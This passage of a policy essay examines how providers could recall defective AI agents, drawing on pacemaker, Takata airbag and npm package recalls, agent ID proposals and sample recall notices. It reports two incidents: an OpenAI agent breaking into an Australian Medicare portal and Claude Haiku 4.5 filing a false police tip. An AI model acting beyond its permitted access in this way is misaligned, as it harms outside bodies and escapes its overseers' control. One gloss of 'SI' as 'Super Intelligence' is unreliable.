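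A second update followed in March 2026. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Boston Scientific pacemaker* (2026) lists 718,456 units under this recall, and the remedy was again new software. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, a warning associated with the battery test was still too sensitive in some cases and could lead doctors to remove pacemakers too early. Boston Scientific was already working on another update. By 18 March 2026 the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue, but these totals do not show how much harm, if any, the first update caused.

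Checks added to an agent can cause similar trouble. If the corrected accounts-payable agent flags too many genuine changes of bank details, suppliers will go unpaid and some customers will turn the check off.

### Limits short of shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early systematic account of how a developer could restrict an AI model already in use. They focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but some of their measures, such as limits on a model's autonomy and tool use, suit agents particularly well. The table applies their five categories to the accounts-payable agent.

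| Type of measure | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Use for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by user | Block certain users, or keep access only for approved ones | Suspend the agent only for customers with recently changed supplier accounts |
| Limits by frequency | Cap the number of prompts or tool calls | Cap the number of payments per day |
| Limits by capability | Filter outputs or restrict autonomy | Let the agent prepare payments, but have a person release them |
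| Limits by use | Ban high-stakes uses or restrict tools | Block payments to recently changed accounts |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Disable the agent for every customer |

How well these measures work depends on the fault. A cap on the number of payments would do little here, because one large payment to a false account counts the same as a small one to a real supplier. Blocking payments to recently changed accounts would target the payments that cause the losses, while most suppliers would still get their money on time. A developer can combine several limits and set some to take effect automatically when a fault spreads too fast for people to respond.

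O'Brien and colleagues accept that their approach works only where the developer controls access to the model and is largely unenforceable for open-weight models. Destroying a model and its data, their most drastic form of shutdown, would be a poor first step in an agent recall because it could erase the records a provider needs to trace false payments.

They also warn that a shutdown can break customers' own applications and, in some industries, cause deaths or serious economic losses. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. Their examples of actual withdrawals are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days, so few people had come to depend on either. They expect companies to become more reluctant to withdraw a model as more products rely on it.

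They propose arranging fallbacks in advance and keeping the service running for approved customers who need it most. In one scenario, a developer limits the number of prompts per hour for everyone except selected users such as emergency services. A later bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also includes partial measures, covering slowing and suspension as well as shutdown. But that bill is about the most powerful systems, and an office agent would need limits designed around the tools it uses.

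### A rule for comparing the options

Doctors have a formal precedent for this choice. In *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, Amin and colleagues (2006) modeled whether to replace a recalled device immediately or continue monitoring it, and preferred replacement when it led to better survival. For patients who depend on a pacemaker, replacement was usually justified once the failure rate exceeded 0.3%. For defibrillators, the threshold was usually 3%, but it fell to nearly 1% if the operation was very safe or the patient's risk of a fatal heart rhythm was high. The patient's age and the remaining life of the device had the least effect on the decision.

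The same reasoning gives a simple rule for agents. For each possible measure, the provider estimates

expected harm = harm from the remaining defect + harm from the remedy + harm from lost service

and chooses the measure with the lowest total. Each term is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The estimate should cover the period until a better measure becomes available, and it should include harm to outsiders such as unpaid suppliers. Otherwise a provider could make a dangerous agent look safe by counting only its own costs and those of its customers.

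Suppose the accounts-payable provider needs 14 days to check all the bank details in the agent's memory. Until then, the average customer and its suppliers can expect to lose $400 through false details already stored and $200 through new false changes that the defective version accepts. The corrected version prevents the new changes but is expected to cause $20 of harm through installation faults and false alarms. Holding payments to changed accounts prevents 90% of the losses it covers but delays some genuine payments. Disabling the agent costs $700 in staff time and late payments, and still leaves $40 of losses because some employees will copy false account numbers from the agent's records. The table shows the results per hosted customer. All the numbers are invented.

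| Measure | Remaining defect | Remedy | Lost service | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the agent running | $600 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Install the corrected version | $400 | $20 | $0 | $420 |
| Hold payments to changed accounts | $60 | $0 | $70 | $130 |
| Install the corrected version and hold payments to accounts already changed | $40 | $20 | $60 | $120 |
| Disable the agent | $40 | $0 | $700 | $740 |

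The best choice is to correct the agent and hold the suspicious payments. Disabling the agent is worse than doing nothing, even though it would prevent most of the fraud. Correcting the agent without holding payments leaves much of the risk in place, because two-thirds of the expected losses come from details the agent has already stored.

The result depends on the quality of the update. If the update's expected harm were $40 instead of $20, the provider would do better to impose only the hold and spend the 14 days testing the corrected version. That would be a sensible precaution in any case, given Boston Scientific's experience. Lifting an unnecessary hold is also much easier than recovering a payment to a thief.

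The best option can also depend on how much a customer loses without the agent. A customer whose staff can easily take over the payments might lose only $50 in two weeks. Disabling the agent would then cost that customer and its suppliers $90 in total, less than any other option. A provider should therefore let customers switch the agent off, even if it does not require all of them to do so.

If the agent never stored the date or source of each change, the provider cannot tell which payments to hold and must choose between correcting the agent and disabling it. Correction is better with the numbers in the table, where the expected loss from stored details is $400, but disabling becomes better once that loss rises to about $760. Poor records can therefore justify a shutdown where a narrow restriction would otherwise have been enough.

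For the 1,200 self-hosted customers, the provider also has to estimate how many will act. If 25% install the corrected version together with the hold, roughly the share of Abbott's patients who had the pacemaker update, the average expected harm is $480 per customer, because the other 75% still face the full $600. If the hold alone is a simple setting that 80% switch on, the average falls to $224. The hold alone would therefore prevent much more harm overall, although it protects each customer who uses it slightly less.

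The weak point of such a calculation is its inputs. Amin and colleagues could test a range of failure rates for devices that doctors had studied for years, but an agent provider may have only a few days of evidence about a new fault. The provider also has a commercial reason to underestimate the losses and overestimate the cost of a shutdown. EU device law partly addresses this by having the authority assess for itself whether the manufacturer's action is adequate. An agent provider could at least publish its estimates and show how much each would have to change before another measure became better.

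None of these options reaches the 300 reseller customers whom the provider cannot identify. On the same assumptions, their expected harm over two weeks is still $600 each, or $180,000 in total. If the provider chooses the best measure for everyone else, these customers make up 3% of all customers but account for about 12% of the remaining expected harm.

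## Finding every installation and integration

A company can recall only the products it can find, and US recall figures suggest that registration makes a large difference. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate for 2021 recalls was 61.5% for vehicles and below 20% for each of tyres, child seats and other equipment. For 2024 recalls, it was 73.4% for vehicles and between 12.3% and 57.3% for the other three types. NHTSA gives registration as the main reason. Most owners register their vehicles with a state, so manufacturers can obtain accurate names and addresses.

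The lack of state registration could explain the low completion rates, but the figures do not separate its effect from other causes. Children outgrow their seats, tyres wear out, and people have less reason to spend an afternoon on a cheap product than on a car. The completion rate for one of the three product types also rose from under 20% to 57.3% in three years, so products without state registration do not always have low rates.

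Car makers trace vehicles by vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to each vehicle. A manufacturer lists the VINs of cars with a defective part from its production records, then matches them to owners using state records. Owners can also look up recalls by VIN on NHTSA's website, which helps people who bought a car second-hand and never received a recall letter. Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, which combines a model code with production details such as a lot or serial number. A hospital can use it to check whether it has devices from a recalled lot in stock.

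These codes narrow a recall to the affected units, but a unit can be traced to its owner only if someone recorded who has it. Tyres also carry identification numbers, but tyre recalls still lag far behind vehicle recalls.

### What a provider needs to trace

A register of cars needs little more than a VIN and an owner for each car, but a register of agents would have to cover more parts in more places, and different people hold the records.

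| What to trace | Why a recall needs it | Record that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Separates defective copies from sound ones | Agent identifier or update log |
| Deployer | Can install a correction or switch the agent off | Activation record |
| Reseller | Leads to customers the provider never dealt with | Sales record |
| Model supplier | Can say when the model changed and which accounts use it | Bill of materials |
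| Memory stores | May hold false details that survive an update | Provider's storage records, or the deployer's own inventory |
| Credentials issued | Show which outside accounts the agent can still enter | Agent's credential store and the outside services' lists of authorised software |
| Connected tools | May contain the fault, or may have passed its effects on | Bill of materials and the deployer's settings |
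| Sub-agents | May repeat the fault on other machines | Links between agent identifiers |

The accounts-payable provider has most of this information for its 8,500 hosted customers. For the 1,200 self-hosted customers, it probably knows the deployer and perhaps the version, but not which tools the customer has connected since installation.

### Serial numbers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an action to the agent that took it and to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea and cited product recalls as one thing that serial numbers make possible. Each of their IDs covers one "instance", roughly one user's continuing session with an AI system, and combines a code shared by every instance of the system with a code unique to that instance. They suggest that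 the ID could also carry or link to a description of the system, a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that agents from the same release share a version tag and a model hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters. The paper calls these "partial identifiers" because they identify a group of agents but not an individual agent. A provider can use partial identifiers to define which agents a recall covers, but it needs a unique identifier to tell whether a particular customer has installed the correction.

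A single session is too small a unit for this purpose, however. A business might run thousands of sessions with the accounts-payable agent in a year, all using the same stored bank details and credentials. The recall should count these as one installation, with the sessions listed under it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance in a way that is closer to this, as the model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, including the tools, memory and interaction history.

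Existing credentials are a poor substitute for such an identifier. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that a token issued by one service cannot link an agent's activity there to its activity at another service, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. IP addresses are also unreliable because they can change and several users can share one.

An identifier also has to work outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one domain, from global identifiers that anyone on the internet can use. It recommends a way to map global identifiers to local ones. If a bank noticed that an agent was paying a known thief, it could report the global identifier, and the provider could use it to look up the installation.

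These links would help most with sub-agents. In one scenario from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, an agent creates several sub-agents through different companies to make scam calls, and investigators follow the linked IDs back to the original agent and its user. A recall also has to follow the links forwards, from a defective agent to everything it started. But a user can easily avoid the links by copying the contents of one session into a new one, and detecting this would require the company to compare users' inputs, which is intrusive.

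The proposal is weakest for the customers who are hardest to find. Chan, Kolt and colleagues leave for future work the question of how people who run agents themselves would obtain IDs, and they do not examine chains of deployers in depth. When one company resells access to another's system, they expect that the original company would need to work with the reseller so that the end user receives an ID.

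### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. If a component proves faulty, its users can search these lists to see which products contain it. The lists do not show who has those products, so a recall also needs a customer register. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components.

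A list of code libraries would leave out too much about an agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an agent ID that comes close to a full bill of materials. It would record who created, deployed and controls the agent, its software version, a hash of its core model parameters, and the libraries and other agent services it relies on. The list of libraries and services is optional, but leaving it out would be a mistake for an agent that handles money. If another company's tool caused the fault, that list would be the quickest way to find the affected agents.

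A bill also has to stay current. The deployer may connect a new tool without telling the provider, and a model supplier may change a hosted model without changing its name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. A bill that lists the wrong version could be worse than none, because a deployer might conclude that the recall did not apply. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes supply chain mapping among the problems that still need technical work.

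### Agent identity standards in 2026

Standards for agent identity were still unsettled at the start of December 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists several candidates, including OAuth, which lets a user authorise software to act in another service, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The most useful candidate for recalls may be SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across many systems.

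The paper also asks some basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity must contain and whether the identity should be permanent or last only for one task. The answer matters for recalls. If an identity expires with its task, a provider can use it months later only if somebody kept the record. The project would begin with agents inside businesses and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. In mid-November NIST was still soliciting comments, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page uses for AI.)

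Agent Name Service (ANS) is closer to a public register. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, welcomed it on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations, as 3BL's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) reports. The specification covers naming, registration, versioning and a public log. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives an example name that combines a version number with an internet domain. With such names, a provider could in principle search the log for a defective version and contact the owner of each domain. But the specifications are still drafts, and the service is mainly for agents that have to prove their identity to other agents. A self-hosted agent that reads invoices and logs in to one bank may have no reason to register.

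*Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, has proposed a verifiable version that would show which organisation sent an agent. The *ARD Specification* describes a protocol for finding published agents and tools, but it is of little help in finding copies that customers have already installed. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) calls the competition between agent protocols a "land grab". Edwards runs two companies in the field and so has a stake in the outcome, but the description fits. If several registers survive, a provider will have to search all of them.

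### Deleted packages and copied models

In September 2025 a developer deleted a malicious tool for AI agents from npm, a public registry of software packages, but the copies already in use kept running. The tool, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through a service called Postmark. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The security firm Koi found that 15 versions had worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September.

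When a programmer installs a package, npm sends a copy to the programmer's machine. Deleting the original from the registry prevents new downloads but doesn't remove that copy. As Koi warned, agents with the malicious version would keep leaking email until somebody removed it from each machine. In the AI Act's terms, the deletion resembles a withdrawal, which stops a product from reaching the market, rather than a recall.

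Nobody had a list of the people to warn. Postmark had no connection with the package, so it could only publish an alert telling users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, while ThaiCERT reported about 1,643 downloads in total. Download counts are a weak guide to the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times and one download may serve a whole company.

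Koi also says that such tools do not appear in companies' software inventories. The firm sells a product that monitors these packages, so it benefits when companies worry about them. The problem is still serious for recalls, because a company is likely to ignore a warning about a tool it does not know it has.

Removing the tool may not be enough either. In May 2026, OSV's *Malicious code in @squawk/mcp (npm)* (2026), an advisory about a different MCP package, told users to treat any computer with the package as fully compromised, because an outsider might have taken control of the machine. A register should therefore keep its entry for an installation after the deployer removes the software, so that the provider doesn't lose track of the machines that most need checking.

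Open-weight models are harder to trace than packages because people modify them as well as copy them. A developer can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but the hash changes if somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular job) or converts it to a smaller format. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier that links to the original. This could work where a company offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company handles every new version. But someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave out the link and publish the result under another name.

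The developer of a faulty open-weight model can search public registries for copies, but it cannot tell what share of all copies it has found. A more practical approach is for the developer to publish the names and hashes of the affected versions, which firms that build agents on the model could check against their own bills of materials. This would miss private copies and derivatives whose makers hid their origin, but it would reach many of the agents that businesses use.

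### The privacy objection

A register that makes every agent traceable could also make their users traceable. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. An agent's requests can reveal much more about a person than a browsing history does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services see the same identifier, they can combine these details.

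Chan, Kolt and colleagues add that criminals could steal a company's database of IDs and user accounts, or a government could force the company to hand it over. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

Several measures can reduce the risk. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' identities and release them only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. They leave open who could request the information and on what grounds. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose selective disclosure, which would show each party only the details it needs, though they accept that a recipient could pass those details on. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority to act without learning who granted it.

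A recall register can also collect much less data than the systems that worry Flanagan. It only has to record that an installation exists, which version it runs and how to reach the person responsible. The deployer can keep the history of what the agent did until somebody needs it to trace the damage. A provider could even avoid collecting names by publishing a list of defective versions for each installation to check, as a car owner checks a VIN against a recall list. But the provider could not then count the installations that never checked, or contact their owners.

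For an agent sold to businesses, commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than personal privacy. A reseller may fear that if it shares its customer list, the provider will sell to those customers directly. An intermediary could solve this too by holding the list and forwarding recall notices.

### Tracing the 300 reseller customers

The accounts-payable provider still has some leads on the 300 customers it cannot identify. The resellers' bank records may show who paid them. If these customers' copies of the agent check the provider's server for updates, the server's logs will show which versions are still running, and the provider may be able to display a warning inside the agent without knowing the customer's name. If the copies use a hosted model, the model's supplier knows whose account pays for it.

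Banks and email services could also help, because they can list the accounts that have authorised a particular program. They may not be able to single out the defective version, though. Flanagan reports that engineers at the standards meeting discussed how loosely OAuth's client identifiers distinguish a program from one running instance of it. A bank may also refuse to name its customers, but it could forward a warning to everyone who had authorised the agent.

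These searches would take time, and each would find only some customers. A single record made at activation would have worked better, with an installation identifier, the version, the reseller, the model and connected tools, and a contact address for the person responsible. The agent could update the version automatically after each change. The contact address would still go out of date, as car owners' addresses do, unless the provider asked customers to confirm it from time to time.

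Customers also need a reason to register. Drivers register their cars because the state requires it, and manufacturers can then use the records for recalls. An agent's provider could require activation before the agent can make payments. Banks could go further and refuse large payments from agents without an ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues identify such payments as a good place to require IDs, but advise against a universal requirement.

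The invented figures for expected harm give a rough idea of what the missing record would be worth. A customer who installs the corrected version and holds suspicious payments reduces the expected harm over two weeks from $600 to $120. If the provider found all 300 customers and all of them acted, they would avoid $144,000 of expected harm, or $36,000 if only a quarter acted.

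## Notifying deployers, users and people the agent affected

After a provider locates an installation, someone still has to read the provider's notice and act on it. Car makers often fail at this stage. US rules require them to send every registered owner a first-class letter, but one manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). One reason is that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address each year.

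Most of NHTSA's evidence comes from the recalls of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode and throw metal fragments into the car. These were the largest vehicle recalls in US history, covering an estimated 67 million inflators. The recalls' independent monitor, John Buretta, worked with NHTSA and 19 car makers on new ways to reach owners.

### Trials in the Takata recalls

NHTSA reports that letters from state motor vehicle departments brought repair rates two to three times those of manufacturers' notices alone. Emails to toll-account holders did eight to ten times better than other outreach. Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) describes how the organisers ran these trials and several others. The emissions-test result in the table comes from an earlier edition, published in January 2020.

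| Messenger | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State motor vehicle departments | Letters with the department's logo in 18 states, set against states without letters or against a projected repair rate | Repairs rose by about 200% in the examples given |
| Compton Water District, California | Letters with the district's logo, set against the rest of California and states without such letters | Repair rates 234–244% higher |
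| Virginia E-ZPass, a toll-road operator | About 37,000 emails to account holders with unrepaired airbags | More than an eightfold increase in repairs |
| Car insurers | Three mailings that used insurers' contact details, set against mailings that used registration records | 13–20% repaired, against less than 2% |
| Emissions test stations | Notice during a test that the state requires, set against notice from independent repair shops | Nearly 54% repaired, against 25% where the shops received no payment |
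| Canvassers in Houston | Home visits to owners of high-risk cars | 85% of the owners they spoke to booked a repair |

None of these was a randomised experiment, and some changed the sender and the address at the same time. Insurers bill their customers, so they tend to have current addresses, and much of their advantage may come from writing to the right person. The water district used addresses the manufacturers already had, which suggests that a familiar sender helps, but its letters were also an extra reminder that owners elsewhere didn't get. The comparison that came closest to testing the sender alone used postcards. Those from local dealers drew over six times the response of one manufacturer's standard ones, though fewer than 3% of owners responded to either.

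The large multiples are also increases from low rates. Even after its letters went out, Ohio recorded fewer than 50 repairs per 1,000 unrepaired inflators at each reporting date, and the effect of such mailings typically lasted about four weeks. Under a later grant programme that covered recalls beyond Takata, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls. Owners had nearly 2 million of them (about 21%) repaired while the programmes ran, although some of those owners would have acted anyway.

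### What makes people act on a notice

Some owners received the Takata letters and still did nothing. In interviews, people who had been sent several notices often could not remember any. Many thought the airbag might fail to inflate, when the danger was that it could explode. Others suspected a scam because the letters looked like advertising.

NHTSA and the monitor drew advice from this research. The notice should come from a sender the owner trusts and show the owner's model of car. Words such as "kill" and "explode" prompted more action than "defective" or "faulty". Owners also need to know that the repair is free, how long it takes and what to do next. Reminders help, and two-thirds of survey respondents wanted several a month. Using more than one channel also helps, because some people ignore letters but answer the phone.

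OHS Online's *The Takata Recall Hits Home* (2018) describes a postcard from Toyota and NHTSA whose main message was "Your Airbag is Dangerous. It Must Be Repaired." The writer looked up the car, found a dealer and called to book the repair. This is only one owner's experience, and NHTSA acknowledges that the field lacks peer-reviewed research linking particular messages to repairs. Some of its advice rests on what owners told interviewers they would prefer.

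Publishing a recall online is a poor substitute for contacting people. Only 18% of the people NHTSA surveyed in 2019 had used its website to check for recalls. Research published by Traffic Safety Marketing (2024) found that drivers typically look into a recall only after a letter arrives, and that more of the lower-income participants mentioned missing or late letters.

Some newer cars show recall messages on the dashboard screen. In a typical system, the message appears when the car starts and returns every seven days unless the driver dismisses it. If the car is still unrepaired after 90 days, the cycle starts again. An agent could improve on this by showing its warning whenever somebody approves a payment. But an unattended agent's warning may go unseen, so the provider should also call or write to a named person.

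Under Article 36 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a recall notice for a consumer product must carry the heading "Product safety recall", describe the hazard clearly and tell consumers what to do. It must avoid terms that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", and it must not say that no accidents have been reported. The same rules would improve notices about an agent sold only to businesses, because busy customers may postpone acting on a recall that the provider calls a "precautionary update".

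### The Philips order

In the United States, the FDA can order a company to notify people again if its first attempt fails. Philips Respironics recalled breathing machines in June 2021 because their foam could break down and cause serious or even life-threatening injury. Drugwatch's *FDA* (2022) reports that about nine months later, the FDA estimated that only half of the people with affected machines had registered for a replacement. Some patients had not registered because they did not know about the recall.

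The FDA called Philips's efforts "inadequate" and ordered the company to notify patients, prescribers, equipment suppliers, distributors and retailers within 45 days. Philips also had to explain how to register. The agency recommended monthly updates telling registered patients when to expect a replacement and how fast the company was replacing machines. The FDA says a court-backed plan later required Philips to try several times to contact any patient or supplier who needed to act.

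Two features of this order would suit agents. The order's test was whether patients knew of the danger, and the law behind it covers "any other person" who should receive notice to eliminate the risk. For an agent, that could include a supplier whose money went to a thief. But the 45-day limit would be much too long, because a thief can empty an account in a day.

### Deployers, users and outsiders

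An agent recall needs separate notices for deployers, users and people the agent affected. The deployer can install a correction, change settings and preserve records, so it needs to know which versions are faulty, what the danger is, which steps to take first and what the provider has already done.

An agent's users may not be the people who manage the software. In a company, the IT department might receive the provider's email while an accounts clerk continues to approve payments. The clerk's notice should explain which of the agent's results are unreliable and what to do instead, and it can leave out version numbers.

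Outsiders need the most explanation because they may not know that the agent exists. Their notice has to name the organisation that used the agent, describe what the agent did and when, and give enough detail for them to find those actions in their own records. It should also name a person they can call. The duty to inform in Article 20 of the AI Act does not cover them.

Two cases in 2026 show how late notice to those affected can come. In each, an AI agent had acted on a public body that knew nothing about it. Neither case was a recall, because both agents were working for their own developers.

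On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI first told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team's record.

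OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of this delay, but Services Australia had a 24-hour security centre, and a phone call might have reached it the same day.

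The content of the email was better than its timing. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, what the model had read, and that it had created a test file. OpenAI also reported finding no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records. This differs from the reassurance the EU prohibits because it tells a particular recipient what probably did not happen to its own data. A provider that has checked should include such reassurance and describe the check.

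In the second case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when it submitted a form to the Philadelphia police claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission and two days before the company published its report.

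The spam filter prevented any harm, but if the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough to waste a lot of work. The case also shows why a public report cannot replace direct notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable, but a police department could not have recognised its own case from a general description of a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic had also notified each government agency involved.

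Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans to create an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. Such a duty would help with computer break-ins, but it might not cover a false police tip or a misdirected payment. Notifying the government also does not inform the people affected, such as a supplier still waiting for the misdirected money.

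### Three notices for the accounts-payable agent

The accounts-payable provider has an extra difficulty, because an urgent message about bank details looks like the fraud it is trying to stop. Its notices should never ask for a password or an account number, and recipients should be able to verify them through a channel they already use. The provider also can't trust the contact details in the agent's memory, because a thief who changed a supplier's bank account may have changed its email address too, in which case the warning would go to the thief.

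A notice to a self-hosted customer could read as follows, with invented names and dates.

A recall notice to deployers might read: "**Urgent payment recall: your agent may be sending money to criminals.** From 3 March to 31 May, version 4.2 of your accounts-payable agent accepted emailed changes to suppliers' bank details without checking them. Please do the following today. (1) Turn on 'Hold changed accounts' in the payment settings, which takes two minutes and stops payments to any account changed since 3 March. (2) Install version 4.3, which is free. It checks new changes but does not correct details already in the agent's memory, so keep the hold on. (3) Call every supplier on the attached list, using a phone number you had before 3 March. (4) Keep the agent's logs and stored records, which you may need to recover money. We will never ask for your password or bank details. To check that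 this notice is genuine, call the number in your contract. We will contact you every day until you confirm that the hold is on."

The provider should begin its notice to the 8,500 hosted customers by explaining that it has already applied the hold and the new version, since they will otherwise wonder why some payments have stopped. It should then ask them to call the suppliers on the list.

Employees who use the agent need a shorter message, ideally on the screen where they approve payments:

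> **Do not release payments to accounts changed since 3 March**
>
> The agent may have stored a criminal's account number under a supplier's name. Do not copy account numbers from the agent into the bank's website. Call the supplier on a phone number from an old contract or invoice. If you have already released a payment to a changed account, call our bank immediately, then tell the finance manager. If a supplier asks about a missing payment, do not promise it is on its way until you have checked the account.

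The customer should notify the supplier, which knows the customer but has probably never heard of the software company that provides the agent. The provider can draft the notice and list the affected payments.

> **We may have sent your money to the wrong account.** Mercer Foods uses an AI agent to pay invoices. On 11 April the agent received an email in your company's name and changed the bank details we hold for you without checking with you. On 28 April it sent $8,200 for invoice 1187 to an account ending in 4471, then emailed you to say we had paid. If that account is not yours, you have not received this money. Please call Dana Ortiz in our accounts department on the number you normally use for us. Do not reply with your bank details. We have stopped further payments to this account, and Dana will call you about the invoice by Friday even if we have not heard from you.

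A customer may put off this letter because it is embarrassing or invites a claim. The provider should ask the customer to confirm within a few days that the letter has been sent, and the provider's contracts should let it write to suppliers itself if the customer does nothing. The first letter should go out before the investigation is complete. It can state what is known from the records so far and give the date of the next update.

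The Virginia toll trial offers a model for reaching the 300 customers who bought from resellers. Car makers supplied the identification numbers of unrepaired cars, and the state matched these to licence plates. E-ZPass then matched the plates to its accounts and sent the emails. Afterwards it returned only the identification numbers of the matched cars, so the organisers could count repairs without seeing customers' names. A bank could do the same for agents if it recorded each installation's identifier when allowing it to make payments.

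### Refusing service to unrepaired versions

Besides sending notices, Australia temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. Its completion rate was 99.9%, according to NHTSA. In the United States, where owners could ignore the letters, the rate across the ten highest-priority groups was 79% in December 2020, despite an unusually intensive campaign. The two countries may have counted differently, and NHTSA does not estimate what Australia would have achieved with letters alone. Still, the size of the gap suggests that compulsion can get many owners to act who would not respond to persuasion.

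For an agent, the equivalent is to refuse service to unrepaired versions. A provider can do this for hosted agents and for any self-hosted agent that depends on one of its servers, such as a licence server. If everything runs on the customer's own machines, a bank or email service that the agent uses could reject the old version instead. But an old copy might report a false version number, so the service would need a way to check with the provider that the installation had been updated.

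NHTSA warns that registration bans fall hardest on people with few other means of transport, people who don't speak English and owners of older cars, who tend to have lower incomes. A version ban would probably be hardest on small firms with no IT staff. Those firms need help with the update before the deadline, and perhaps someone to install it for them. The Takata monitor found that offering to send a technician increased repairs even among owners who then went to a dealer.

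Maryland has a narrower rule that bars taxis and other cars for hire from operating with open safety recalls. The case for requiring compliance is stronger for these vehicles because their passengers share the risk without having chosen to ignore the recall. Suppliers are in much the same position when a customer keeps running a faulty payment agent.

The provider can also limit the ban to the dangerous function. It could impose the hold on changed accounts from the first day, then block all payments by the old version once it has tested the corrected one and given customers a deadline. On the earlier invented figures, disabling the agent costs a customer and its suppliers about $50 a day in lost service. A customer locked out for one day who then installs the correction with the hold would face about $170 of expected harm over two weeks, compared with $600 if the old version kept running.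 The lockout would have to last more than a week before it did more harm than the defect.

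## Stopping an agent that has tasks under way

Blocking a faulty version prevents it from starting new work, but work it has already started can continue without it. An operator can end an agent's process (the running program) in a second, but by then the accounts-payable agent's next payment may be waiting outside that process, for example in a scheduler or at the customer's bank. The corrected version with a hold on suspicious payments, which was the best measure on the earlier invented figures, still requires a short stop while the provider replaces the software and deals with pending work.

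### Why work continues after the process ends

A separate program usually stores scheduled jobs and starts the agent again at the set time. If the agent has already given the bank a payment order dated next Friday, the bank will pay it whether or not the agent still exists.

Ending the process that is running an agent's task may not stop the task if it came from a queue. In many systems, a copy of the agent takes a message from the queue, does the job and then confirms that it has finished. To protect the business against crashes, the queue passes the message to another copy if the first one stops before confirming.

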